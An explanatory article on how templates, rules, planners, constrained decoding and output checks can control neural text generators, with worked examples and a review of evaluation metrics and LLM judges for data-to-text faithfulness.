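# How far templates, rules and planners can control neural text generators

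## Why neural text generators are hard to control, and what symbolic parts are meant to fix

Natural language generation (NLG) is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that write text in a human language. Some start from existing text, as summarisers do. Others start from data such as football results, weather predictions or the heart-rate record of a baby in intensive care. In March 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a minor earthquake near Beverly Hills within three minutes by using a program that put the incoming readings into gaps in a prepared text (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017, *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*).

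Such programs follow instructions that a person wrote and can read. Most generators now use neural networks, which learn to write from large collections of text. Their output is more fluent and varied, but it does not reliably match a specification. Hybrid generation combines a neural model with a symbolic component to try to restore that reliability. A symbolic component consists of discrete, readable items: templates, rules, plans or program code. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Synergizing Machine Learning & Symbolic Methods*, found such combinations in text classification, question answering and reasoning as well as generation.

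A small example from Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019), in *Step-by-Step*, shows what a specification can ask for. The input is two facts:

- (John, birthPlace, London)
- (John, employer, IBM)

The input is two fact triples, each stating one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The task is to write a short text that is faithful to the input, meaning that it expresses both facts and nothing else.

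### How a neural generator writes a sentence

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It first turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list, of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic transform these vectors using weights set during training, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

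Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then has to pick a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here *all*. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so *that* comes up in about 8 runs out of 100. The program can change these probabilities by dividing every score by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of *all* rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text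 back into the network and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

To get a text about John, a user puts the two triples and an instruction in the prompt, which is the text the model continues. The facts make some continuations more probable, but no step in the loop compares the generated text with the facts. A model can write a check of its own draft, and this may well help, but it generates that check through the same loop.

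Sampling adds the risk of choosing an implausible token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature never removes the tail of the distribution, so every token keeps a probability above zero. If each step has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain one. If the chance is 0.1%, the figure is still about 39%. These figures assume that every step carries the same independent risk, which is a simplification, and a text can recover from an odd word. Sampling only from the few most probable tokens reduces the problem, and greedy decoding removes the randomness. But neither method makes the text faithful, because the most probable continuation can be false, in which case greedy decoding produces the same false sentence on every run.

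For John, the range of possible outputs looks something like this:

| Possible output | Compared with the two facts |
|---|---|
| John, who was born in London, works for IBM. | Faithful |
| IBM employs John, who was born in London. | Faithful |
| John works for IBM. John was born in London. | Faithful |
| John works for IBM. | Leaves out the birthplace |
| John was born in London, where he works for IBM. | Adds a place of work |
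| John, who was born in London, founded IBM. | Changes a relation |

The faithful texts come from Moryossef and colleagues, and the faulty ones are invented examples of errors those researchers list for neural systems. The added place of work is the hardest error to spot, because the sentence reads well and contains every name in the input.

Faithful texts can still differ in structure. Moryossef and colleagues count 12 ways of structuring these two facts, before any choice of words. Four use a single sentence, which can start from London, start from IBM, or start from John and give either fact first. The other eight use two sentences, with two possible orders of the facts and two directions for each fact ("John works for IBM" or "IBM employs John"). A specification may also restrict the structure. For a company newsletter, it would probably put the employer first, but an end-to-end neural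 system, which goes from facts to text in a single learned step, has no separate setting for that.

### Templates, rules and planners

A template is a text with slots to be filled from data. For the running example, a developer might write "[person] was born in [birthPlace] and works for [employer]", and the program prints "John was born in London and works for IBM." Anyone who reads the template can predict what the program will print for the next person in the database. This is why Gatt and Krahmer credit templates with "full control over the quality of the output". The template controls only the wording, so if the database lists the wrong employer, the sentence will too.

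Templates take a lot of work to write, and their output can be monotonous. If some people in the database have no recorded employer, the template leaves a gap, so the developer needs another template for people with only a birthplace, and another for people with only an employer. With *n* optional facts there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, so seven facts require 127 templates. Writing one short template per fact avoids this growth but produces repetitive text, such as "John was born in London. John works for IBM. John has two children."

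Rules solve part of this problem. A rule states a condition and what to do when it holds, e.g. if two neighbouring sentences have the same person as subject, the later one uses a pronoun. That gives "He works for IBM", but only if the program knows which pronoun to use, and the two triples don't include that information. Rules can also encode grammar. Hand-written grammars generalise better than templates, but Gatt and Krahmer note that they tend to need very detailed input, and that good rules for choosing between near-equivalent wordings are difficult to write. For example, a journalist would choose intuitively between "Ivan Rakitic scored for Barcelona in the 4th minute" and "Barcelona player Ivan Rakitic scored after four minutes", but a program would need a rule for making that choice.

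Larger systems split the work into stages. The classical architecture, which Gatt and Krahmer take from earlier work by Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale, has three modules that run one after another:

1. The text planner decides which facts to include and in what order. For John it keeps both facts and puts the birthplace first.
2. The sentence planner groups facts into sentences, finds words for the relations and decides how to refer to things. It puts both facts into one sentence, expresses *employer* as "works for", and uses "John" once and then "who".
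3. The linguistic realiser applies grammar, word forms and punctuation, and prints "John, who was born in London, works for IBM."

Researchers have disputed how standard this pipeline ever was. A well-known weakness is that an early module can make a choice that causes problems several steps later. For example, when the text has a length limit, the text planner has to select the facts before the realiser has finished and the number of characters they take up is known.

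Moryossef and colleagues divide the process into two stages rather than three, which suits hybrid systems better. A planner produces a text plan, an explicit list of the facts to express, their order and the sentence each belongs in. A realiser then turns the plan into sentences. The plan for the sentence above specifies one sentence that gives the birthplace and then the employer. A person can read the plan, a program can compare it with the input, and either can change it before any text is generated.

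### The argument from opacity

What an end-to-end neural system lacks is exactly this readable halfway point, and a common explanation of why such systems are hard to control starts there. Tang, Guerin and Lin (2022), in *Recent Advances in Neural Text Generation*, put it in one clause: neural networks are unstable and hard to control accurately because "their continuous vector spaces are uninterpretable to humans". Traditional models are easier to interpret, they continue, but take expert effort to build, and so some researchers combine the two and supply readable control features to the neural model as extra inputs. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

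1. A neural generator does its work in continuous vector spaces.
2. People cannot interpret these spaces.
3. People cannot accurately control a system whose inner workings they cannot interpret.
4. So neural generators are hard to control accurately (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Templates, rules and traditional planners are readable, and people can control what they produce.
6. When a neural model receives such material as extra input, the control carries over to its output.
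7. Conclusion: readable control features, supplied as extra inputs, make a neural generator easier to control.

Premise 3 is the causal one, and Tang and colleagues assert it without a test. They introduce the whole thought as well known. Later in the survey they give a narrower version: engineers can hardly intervene in the intermediate layers of a network, because they do not understand what the numbers there stand for. That is plausible for someone who wants to edit the layers. It is much less so for someone who only cares about the output, since a program can delete a forbidden token or refuse a finished sentence without reading a single vector. (Experiments with instructions, training and edits to internal states put the premise to a more direct test.)

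Premise 2 is also stronger than the evidence allows. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has found recognisable structure in the vectors. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences and links between different mentions of the same person. A more accurate premise would be that the vectors are hard to interpret and can be interpreted only in part.

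Premise 6 has a different problem. People can read a template in the prompt, but the network turns it into vectors, like all its input. If generators are hard to control because their vectors are unreadable, it is not clear why a template should still control the output once it has become vectors too. It may do so in practice, but this explanation gives no reason to expect it.

Moryossef and colleagues speculate instead that end-to-end systems fail because designers demand too much of the network, which has to structure the information and word it at the same time. If so, a text plan helps because it leaves the network less to decide, and it would help just as much if people could read every vector. This overload explanation is easy to confuse with the opacity explanation because both lead to the same remedy. Tang and colleagues argue for explicit stages from a comparison in which neural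 pipelines mostly produced better text than end-to-end systems. But every stage of those pipelines is a network full of unreadable vectors, so the result fits the overload explanation at least as well as the opacity one.

### Two families of hybrid, and an overlap

Tang and colleagues sort hybrid systems into two families. One starts from a traditional system and replaces some of its modules with neural networks. In their example, Luo and colleagues added a neural module that stitches text together to a template-based data-to-text system, to reduce the human work involved. The other starts from a neural model and guides it with material from a non-neural technique. Wang and colleagues gave a neural dialogue system template-generated responses as additional input, and Zhai and colleagues used a symbolic "agenda generator" to plan a story that neural models then wrote.

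The families describe where a design came from, and they overlap. For example, if a symbolic planner orders the facts about John and a neural network words them, the system is both a traditional pipeline with a neural realiser and a neural generator with a symbolic plan as its input. Neither label helps much in judging whether the symbolic part controls the text. It is more useful to ask at what point the symbolic part acts.

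### Four places where a symbolic part can act

A symbolic part can act on the input. The developer adds a template, a rule or a plan to what the model receives, without changing how it generates text. This is soft guidance: it shifts the probabilities, often by a great deal, but rules nothing out, so the output may not follow it. This is true even when the guidance itself comes with a hard guarantee. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) describes a planning stage whose plans provably contain all the input facts and no others, but a neural network then writes the sentences, and the proof does not cover them.

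A stricter method is to intervene during decoding. In constrained decoding, code outside the model removes the tokens that would break a formal rule before each draw. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a grammar determines the permitted tokens. Suppose a rule forbids *all* in the toy example above. The program sets the probability of *all* to zero and rescales the rest, so *the* goes from 0.33 to about 0.59. Sampling then cannot produce *all* at that point. This is a hard constraint, a rule enforced by code so that a finished output cannot break it. The method can enforce only what the rule can express, and it is far harder to write a grammar that requires a sentence about John to be true than one that requires it to contain "London" and "IBM".

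Code can also check the finished text and then accept it, reject it or send it back for another try. This guarantees that nothing leaves the system without passing the check, but the guarantee is only as strong as the check. A check for the strings "London" and "IBM" catches the output that left out the birthplace, but lets through the claim that John founded the company. The result must also affect what the system does. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, describes the "decorative check", whose result the system records but never uses. If every attempt fails, the system must have something else to print, or print nothing.

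Finally, the symbolic part can replace the neural model, either for the whole text or for the parts that matter most. In one pattern defined by Handschuh and colleagues, the model writes the phrasing around a value and the rules insert the value word for word. "IBM" then appears exactly as it does in the database, though the words around it could still say that John left the company. When templates and rules produce the whole text, the guarantee is as strong as possible, but the system again takes more labour to build and its output is less varied. These drawbacks may be shrinking. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) uses language models to write a readable, rule-based generator for fact triples, so the neural part finishes its work before any text is generated.

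Handschuh and colleagues showed how much it matters where rules are applied. They tested the same kind of rules in two positions, on the task of reaching the right decision at the end of an intake interview. When the rules were in the prompt and the model applied them itself, it got at least 58 of 60 conversations right in interviews of up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. When a rule engine applied the rules and the model handled only the language, all 770 runs ended correctly. The gap was very small for short interviews, and its size will not transfer directly to text generation, because the interviews were synthetic, most of the measurements used a single model family, and the outcome was a decision rather than a piece of prose.

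Many systems use several of these places, and the order matters. If a template produces "John was born in London and works for IBM" and a neural model then rewrites the sentence to sound more natural, the template only guides the final text, and nothing about that text is guaranteed unless code checks it again after the rewrite.

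## Deciding what must be controlled and how to measure it

A program can check a finished text only against a written test, so developers need to write the tests before choosing between templates, rules and planners. Suppose an editor wants newsletter items about new colleagues to be short and accurate and to lead with the job. Two developers could build quite different systems from that request and both claim to have followed it. Tests such as "at most 40 words" and "the employer comes before the birthplace" are much less open to interpretation, because every text either passes or fails.

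Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, define a constraint in this spirit. In their terms a condition is a testable statement about the input, and a constraint is a testable statement about the output. "The database lists an employer for John" is a condition, and "the text contains 'IBM'" is a constraint. They sort constraints into lexical, format, semantic, syntactic and utility constraints. For text generated from data, it is more practical to sort requirements by what it takes to check them:

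| Requirement | Example test for a newsletter item | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | At most 40 words, in one paragraph | A program |
| Required and forbidden wording | Contains "IBM" as spelled in the database; does not contain "guru" | A program |
| Order and structure | The employer comes before the birthplace | A program if the wording is predictable, otherwise a reader |
| Faithfulness to the data | Expresses every input fact and nothing else | A reader, or a program in a narrow domain |
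| Qualities such as tone | Sounds friendly to a new colleague | A reader |

The reader can be a person or a judge, meaning a language model that receives the text with instructions and returns a verdict. A program can check for forbidden wording, but detecting forbidden content often requires a reader. For example, a program that bans the word "age" would miss the age given in "John, who has just turned 50".

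Instruction-following benchmarks use code to check roughly the same kinds of requirements. IFEval checks length, keywords and output format with code, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code for format, wording and syntax, and a judge for semantic, business and legal requirements. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.82. *VerIF* (2025) compared code with a language model directly. Code was more accurate on hard constraints such as length and keywords, the language model was more accurate on softer ones, and the combination worked better than either alone.

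Gârbacea and Mei point out that one can verify whether an output satisfies a constraint, but that it is usually hard to measure how fully it does so. If an editor needs a text to mention both IBM and London, one that mentions only IBM contains half the required names but may be useless. A mean compliance of 0.9 over 100 texts can come from ten complete failures or from a small failure in every text. Gârbacea and Mei add that measuring a constraint jointly with relevance or coherence is even harder. "London IBM John" would satisfy a requirement to include those three names but would be useless as a text. Tone is also hard to measure because it has no obvious unit to count. It helps to split a vague quality such as friendliness into narrower questions ("Does the item address the reader directly?"), but someone still has to decide whether the answers together show that the text is friendly.

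### The errors to count

A text can be unfaithful to its input in several ways, and a single pass rate doesn't show which errors a system tends to make. The faulty texts about John show three of these errors. An omission leaves out an input fact (the birthplace), an unsupported addition states something not in the input (the place of work), and a wrong relation links the right names in the wrong way ("founded IBM"). A repetition, as in "John works for IBM, and his employer is IBM," makes a text worse to read but not unfaithful, so it should be counted separately. The error categories should also cover misspelled names and wrong units, which are labeled as distortions in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024).

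Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, turn such labels into scores. Their example has five facts about Marie Curie as input. The text gets three right, gives Krakow instead of Warsaw as the birthplace, leaves out the year of death, and adds that Curie moved to Paris and had a husband called Pierre. Precision measures how much of the text the data supports, and recall measures how much of the data reached the text:

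- precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra) = 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50
- recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted) = 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60

Both additions are true of the real Marie Curie, but they count as errors because the input doesn't support them, and because a model that adds true facts about a famous physicist may well invent facts about John.

Published scores differ in what they count. The slot error rate in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) is the number of missed, incorrect and repeated mentions as a percentage of all slots, so an added claim that belongs to no slot does not affect it. The annotation rules in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) require judges to ignore omissions. A system that wrote almost nothing would do very well on that measure, which is why Song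 and colleagues score coverage of the input separately.

### Why word overlap misses these errors

The traditional automatic scores compare an output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, the best known, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. *YESciEval* (2025) lists insensitivity to meaning among BLEU's limitations.

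Take "John, who was born in London, works for IBM" as the only reference, and ignore punctuation. The false sentence "John, who was born in London, founded IBM" shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 word pairs, 4 of its 6 sequences of three and 3 of its 5 sequences of four. The geometric mean of these four fractions is 0.71. The sentence is one word shorter than the reference, which multiplies the score by 0.88 and gives a BLEU of 0.62. Two faithful sentences do no better:

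| Output | Faithful? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| John, who was born in London, founded IBM. | No | 0.62 |
| IBM employs John, who was born in London. | Yes | 0.62 |
| John, who works for IBM, was born in London. | Yes | 0.48 |

More references would help the faithful variants, but with 12 possible structures for two facts, nobody is likely to write them all.

Overlap scores are somewhat informative when computed over many texts. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) cites a correlation of 0.59 between BLEU and human ratings on WebNLG, a collection of fact triples with matching texts. But *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews many studies that found either no correlation or an inconsistent one between automatic metrics and human judgment.

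A score can rise while accuracy falls. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, then had a model translate the manuals back into English so that an English reader could spot them. Training the model on the manufacturer's own manuals raised chrF, a score based on shared character sequences, from 50.9 to 70.7 on unmodified text. But the share of planted errors that remained visible fell from 81% to 65%. For obligations weakened from "must" to "should" or "may", it fell from 94% to 30%, because the trained model often hid the error by restoring the usual wording.

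### From facts to texts, and from samples to rates

A small error rate per fact compounds over a text, as the risk per token does. If a system gets each fact wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance that a text with *n* facts contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 7% for seven facts and 39% for fifty. To keep 99% of fifty-fact texts free of errors, the rate per fact would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

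Real errors probably cluster, for example around one relation that the model gets wrong. At an error rate of 1% per fact, the share of fifty-fact texts containing an error could range from 1%, if all the errors fell in the same texts, to 50%, if no two fell in the same text. A developer should therefore count the texts that contain errors and report the rate per text next to the rate per fact.

Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that errors are rare. If a reader checks 100 randomly chosen texts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, because at that rate 100 texts would all be free of errors with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. Showing that fewer than 1% of texts contain an error therefore takes about 300 texts with no errors,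 and showing that fewer than 0.1% do takes about 3,000. The texts must also be new, because the calculation doesn't apply if a developer has adjusted the prompt until those same texts came out right.

It also assumes that the checker finds every error. The automatic omission detector in *Probing Omissions and Distortions* had a recall of 0.74, so it missed about a quarter of the omissions. If such a detector flags none of 100 texts, the true omission rate could still be about 4%.

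### People, rules and models as checkers

People make many mistakes when marking errors in generated text, although human annotation is the usual standard. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports generated from data. The researchers reviewed 108 of these annotations and judged only 45% fully correct, compared with 50% for language models on a sample that also included a propaganda task. The crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, and the model o3-mini cost $3.60. Stronger models have come out since, so the comparison probably favors models more now.

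Experts do better, but mainly on average error counts. In the study by Song and colleagues, three specialist researchers annotated 240 texts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.90 for the average number of errors per system, 0.58 for the number in each text and 0.37 for the exact words at fault. For the category "misleading", it was close to zero at every level, so a requirement that texts must not mislead cannot yet be tested reliably.

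Rule-based checkers can be very accurate in a small domain. Dušek and Kasner report that a hand-written script for restaurant descriptions classified 99.5% of one system's outputs correctly. On human-written descriptions of the same kind of data, which vary more in wording, its accuracy was 82%. The restaurant data has only seven relations, while WebNLG has 411. Even for small domains, the rule-based checker in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* took dozens of hours to write. A script will probably be less accurate on a generator whose wording varies more than that of the system it was written for.

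Rules work best on items with a fixed form. In Oksanen's test, a simple rule check caught the planted changes to numbers and units, while a language model trained as a checker caught 85% of the number errors and 62% of the unit errors. But the rule check also raised false alarms on harmless rewrites, such as "N·m" for "Nm". The trained checker was much better with words, finding 93% to 98% of reversed meanings, weakened obligations, missing negations and missing conditions. Running both catches more errors but also produces both sets of false alarms.

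False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. The trained checker found 91% of planted errors and flagged 3.4% of unmodified passages. At these rates, if 1% of passages contained an error, 10,000 passages would produce about 91 correct flags and 337 false ones. Oksanen found that most alerts on real Finnish translations were false.

An older method, by Dušek and Kasner, doesn't require rules for every phrase. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. They turn each triple into a simple sentence and test whether it follows from the output. If it doesn't, the output has omitted that fact. They then test whether the output follows from all the facts together. If it doesn't, the output has added something. For "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", the first test finds that the text doesn't say Blue Spice is a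 pub, and the second finds that the facts don't support the claim about children. The method classified 97.8% of the same system's outputs correctly, using just eight hand-written templates.

Language models used as judges need no templates, but their accuracy varies a lot by error type. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues planted errors in WebNLG data and asked models to list them. They scored the lists by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if a checker finds every error and raises no false alarm:

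| Checker | Omitted | Incorrect | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted as a judge | 81.7 | 78.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 30.8 | 64.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on planted errors | 96.8 | 96.9 | 79.2 |

Strict scoring partly explains the figures for extra content, since the checker had to reconstruct the added fact as a triple that matched the answer exactly. The trained model also had an advantage because its training data contained the same kinds of artificial error. On naturally occurring errors in another collection, its F1 was 68.9, close to GPT-5.1's 68.1.

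Clinical notes produced the opposite pattern. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered one fact in notes based on consultation transcripts, then compared the judges' verdicts on the flawed and clean versions of each note. Across eight judge designs, with ties counted as half, the flawed note got the worse verdict in 79% to 94% of pairs when content was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was removed, where 50% is chance. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) reports a similar weakness in automatic checks of summaries and explains that an omission leaves no text to inspect.

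The most likely reason for the difference is the form of the input. Fact triples are already a checklist that a judge can go through one item at a time, whereas a transcript must first be turned into one. Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts and then checking each against the note improved detection, but their two versions still found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of clean notes. The judges in the main comparison ran without extended reasoning, so current models may do better. Asking about omissions and additions separately is still a simple precaution, and *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* uses a different judge prompt for each.

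Judges are more dependable for ranking systems than for approving single texts. In Song and colleagues' study, the error counts from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.96 when averaged by system, but only at 0.67 text by text. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) notes that judges often react to things other than the quality of a response, so changing the judge can change the size of a measured effect. Before relying on a judge, a developer can plant known errors of each type in correct texts, then count how many the judge finds and how many false alarms it raises on the unaltered texts.

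### A worked scorecard

Suppose the newsletter system writes 300 items, each from a new input containing seven facts. All figures below are invented. Validity means that an output satisfies the formal rules, correctness means that its content is right, and adherence means that it follows the plan, template or rule.

| Measure | Test | Checker | Passed | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
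| Validity | One paragraph, at most 80 words | Program | 300 of 300 (100%) | 99% |
| Adherence | Employer comes first, as the plan asks | Program, with a reader for unclear cases | 276 of 300 (92%) | 89% |
| Correctness | All seven facts and nothing else | Two readers | 279 of 300 (93%) | 90% |
| All three | Same text passes every test | Combined | 260 of 300 (87%) | 83% |

Of the 21 incorrect items, 11 omit a fact, 6 add one and 4 contain a wrong relation. All 21 are valid, so a system that checked only the format would have published them. The last row has to be counted from the individual texts, because 5 items failed on both adherence and correctness. In total, 24 failed on adherence and 21 on correctness, so 40 items have at least one fault. The three separate pass rates average 95%, but this figure doesn't correspond to any actual set of items and makes the system look much better than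 it is.

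## Giving the model a template, an example or a rule as extra input

The simplest way to guide a neural generator is to change only its input. The extra input can be a rough draft made from templates, a similar existing text, or a rule. In a more ambitious variant, the model learns its own templates from the training texts.

Most of the main experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks far smaller than current language models. They show how each method works and how it fails, but a current model would probably make fewer of the same mistakes.

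### Templates that a model rewrites

Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, worked on virtual assistants such as Siri. A program first decides what to tell the user, in the form of a list of actions, and the generator has to put the list into words. The developer writes one short template per action. To offer a flight, the program fills four of them:

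| Action | Filled template |
|---|---|
| Offer the airline | Would you like to fly with American Airlines? |
| Give the departure time | The onward flight takes off at 2:40 pm. |
| State that the flight is nonstop | It is a direct flight. |
| Give the price | The ticket costs $78. |

The program joins these sentences and passes them to T5-small, a network with about 60 million weights that the researchers trained to rewrite such drafts as natural replies. T5-small reduced the four sentences to two: "How about an American Airlines flight that leaves at 2:40 pm ..."

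Reiter (2022), in *Using language models to improve rule/template NLG*, used this example to explain why the method suits commercial developers. The rules determine all the content, and domain experts can edit them. The language model makes the text fluent, so developers don't have to write rules for every awkward case. One template per fact is enough, because the model joins the sentences afterwards. Kale and Rastogi needed about 15 to 30 templates for most services and could ignore plurals and verb agreement.

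They tested the method on 45 services in 20 domains, four of which appeared only in the test. Compared with the same network given only the list of actions, the templates raised BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 27.7 to 29.4 in familiar domains and from 14.9 to 22.2 in new ones. The unedited templates scored only 16.1 in the new domains, partly because they are so stiff.

The templates helped in new domains because they spell out what a field in the data means. The training data had no field for nonstop flights, and without templates the network wrote that a flight "is not stop". The training data had a field for directors but none for actors, so the network called a film's actor its director. With templates, the input already contained the words "acted in", and the network only had to copy them.

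The automatic error count missed much of this. It measured the share of replies in which the network failed to copy at least one value correctly, and it could not check yes-or-no fields such as "nonstop". By that count, the network without templates made errors in only 0.7% of replies in new domains. But human raters also scored whether a reply contained all the information, on a scale of 1 to 3. They gave the network without templates 2.36 and the network with templates 2.55.

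The advantage disappeared when there was plenty of training data. On MultiWOZ, a dialogue collection with 57,000 training examples, the two inputs produced almost the same BLEU score, and templates produced slightly more replies with errors (1.85% against 1.27%). Elder, O'Connor and Foster (2020), in *How to Make Neural Natural Language Generation as Reliable as Templates*, report a neural system that matched a template system's 100% semantic accuracy on E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions. Templates were most useful where the network had been trained on little text about the domain. Current models have been trained on a great deal of text about flights and films, so the gain is probably smaller now.

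Rewriting can also lose facts. The filled templates always contain every value, so any error in the rewritten replies comes from the network. In the 20-domain test, the network introduced errors in 0.4% of replies after training on the full data, and in 3.6% after training on five dialogues per domain. Reiter suspects that more aggressive rewriting would add and drop more facts, and advises developers to begin with simple edits. *Schema-Guided Semantic Accuracy* (2023) also uses the templates to catch such errors. An inference model tests whether the rewritten reply entails the template sentence for each action, much as Dušek and Kasner test fact triples, and the system uses the scores to combine the outputs of two generators. If a reply fails such a check, a system can still print the unedited templates.

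A developer can change what the reply states by editing a template, but has much less control over its wording. If the legal department insists on "The ticket costs $78", the model may still shorten it. To support a new field, the developer only has to write one new template, which is far less work than collecting new dialogues.

Templates need much more careful writing when the system prints them directly. Native speakers curated the template segments for TacoBot, the assistant in *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022), and prepared several paraphrases, and the program picks among these at random. *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (2020) uses a neural model for the paraphrasing, on the grounds that rewording a finished reply is much simpler than writing one from scratch.

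*SynthDST* (2024) reduces the labor further in a system that uses a large language model to rewrite skeleton dialogues as training data. It puts the number of templates in Kale and Rastogi's method at more than 200, and replaces them with templates for 22 general acts, such as requesting or confirming something. Each template has gaps for the domain, the field and the value. Each act has two to four templates, so the total is between 44 and 88 regardless of how many domains the system covers. But a general template doesn't explain what a field such as "nonstop" means. It is safe to assume that a large model will interpret the field correctly without that explanation, which was not a safe assumption for T5-small.

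### Retrieved examples as soft templates

For open-ended material such as news, even one template per fact is too much to ask, because nobody can list the facts in advance. Cao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Retrieve, Rerank and Rewrite*, therefore used existing headlines as "soft templates". Their task was to turn the first sentence of a news article into a headline, and they had 3.8 million such pairs for training. The system works in three steps:

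1. A search engine finds the 30 training sentences most similar to the new one and takes their headlines as candidates.
2. A network predicts how closely each candidate resembles the headline that a person would write, and picks the best.
3. A second part of the network writes a new headline from the sentence and the chosen candidate together.

For an article about qualifying for a motorcycle race in Indonesia, the system found the headline "grid positions for british grand prix" as a template and wrote "grid positions for indonesian grand prix". The same kind of network without a template wrote only "circuit". Over 1,951 test sentences, templates cut the number of headlines shorter than three words from 53 to 1. They also raised ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with the reference, from 35.0 to 37.0.

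In a further test, Cao and colleagues found that the choice of template strongly affects the output. When they supplied a random headline, ROUGE-1 fell to 32.6, well below the result with no template, so a system that retrieves templates also needs a way to reject poor ones. ROUGE-1 rose to 46.2 when they supplied the training headline that best matched the correct answer, but a working system cannot choose templates this way because it does not have the correct answer.

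Retrieved headlines also bring in unrelated content, such as the word "british" above. The chosen templates contained an average of 0.51 names that appeared in neither the source sentence nor the reference. Rewriting reduced this average to 0.30, slightly below the 0.34 for the network without templates. The count doesn't cover wrong numbers or verbs.

A stricter system could keep the template's sentence pattern and replace only the details. *From Standard Summarization to New Tasks and Beyond* (2020) calls this hard editing and contrasts it with soft editing, where the system can reuse parts of the template or depart from it. Hard editing gives more control over the wording, but the result is stiff if the new article doesn't fit the old pattern.

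Peng, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Text Generation with Exemplar-based Adaptive Decoding*, tried to take only the style from the example. Their network has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Instead of giving the decoder the example's words to copy, they used the example to set the decoder's weights. The system stores a number of simple weight matrices P₁ to Pᵣ and combines them:

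P = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λᵣPᵣ

A small network turns the example into a vector **a**, and each matrix Pᵢ has a learned vector **c**ᵢ. The coefficient λᵢ is the inner product of **a** and **c**ᵢ, which is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. Different examples therefore produce slightly different decoders.

On the headline task, this gave a ROUGE-1 of 37.3, compared with 35.8 without an example and 36.0 when the decoder could copy from the example. The WikiBio task is to write the opening sentence of a biography from a table of facts. BLEU on this task was 42.5 without an example, 43.1 with copying, 43.6 with adapted weights and 44.1 with both. The gains are modest, and neither score measures whether the output has the style of the example.

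Peng and colleagues looked at that separately by editing the examples for two articles. One reported that a Portuguese train had derailed near Oporto and killed three people:

| Example supplied | Headline generated |
|---|---|
| Two die in a Britain train collision. | Three killed in Portuguese train derailment. |
| Two people were killed in Britain train collision. | Three people killed in Portuguese train derailment. |
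| A train collision in Canada killed two people. | Portuguese train derails in northern Mexico killing three. |

The second example led the network to add the word "people", and the third changed the sentence structure but also moved the accident to Mexico. Mexico appears in neither the example nor the article, so the network didn't simply copy it. The change from Britain to Canada apparently disturbed the part of the output that depends on place. In the other article, home sales had risen by 11.8%, the biggest gain in 26 years. After an example that mentioned growth of 2.5%, the network wrote that sales grew by 26%.

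Two articles are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that editing an example to change the style can accidentally change the facts. Anyone using this method for the newsletter should choose examples without names or numbers, or check the names and numbers in the output.

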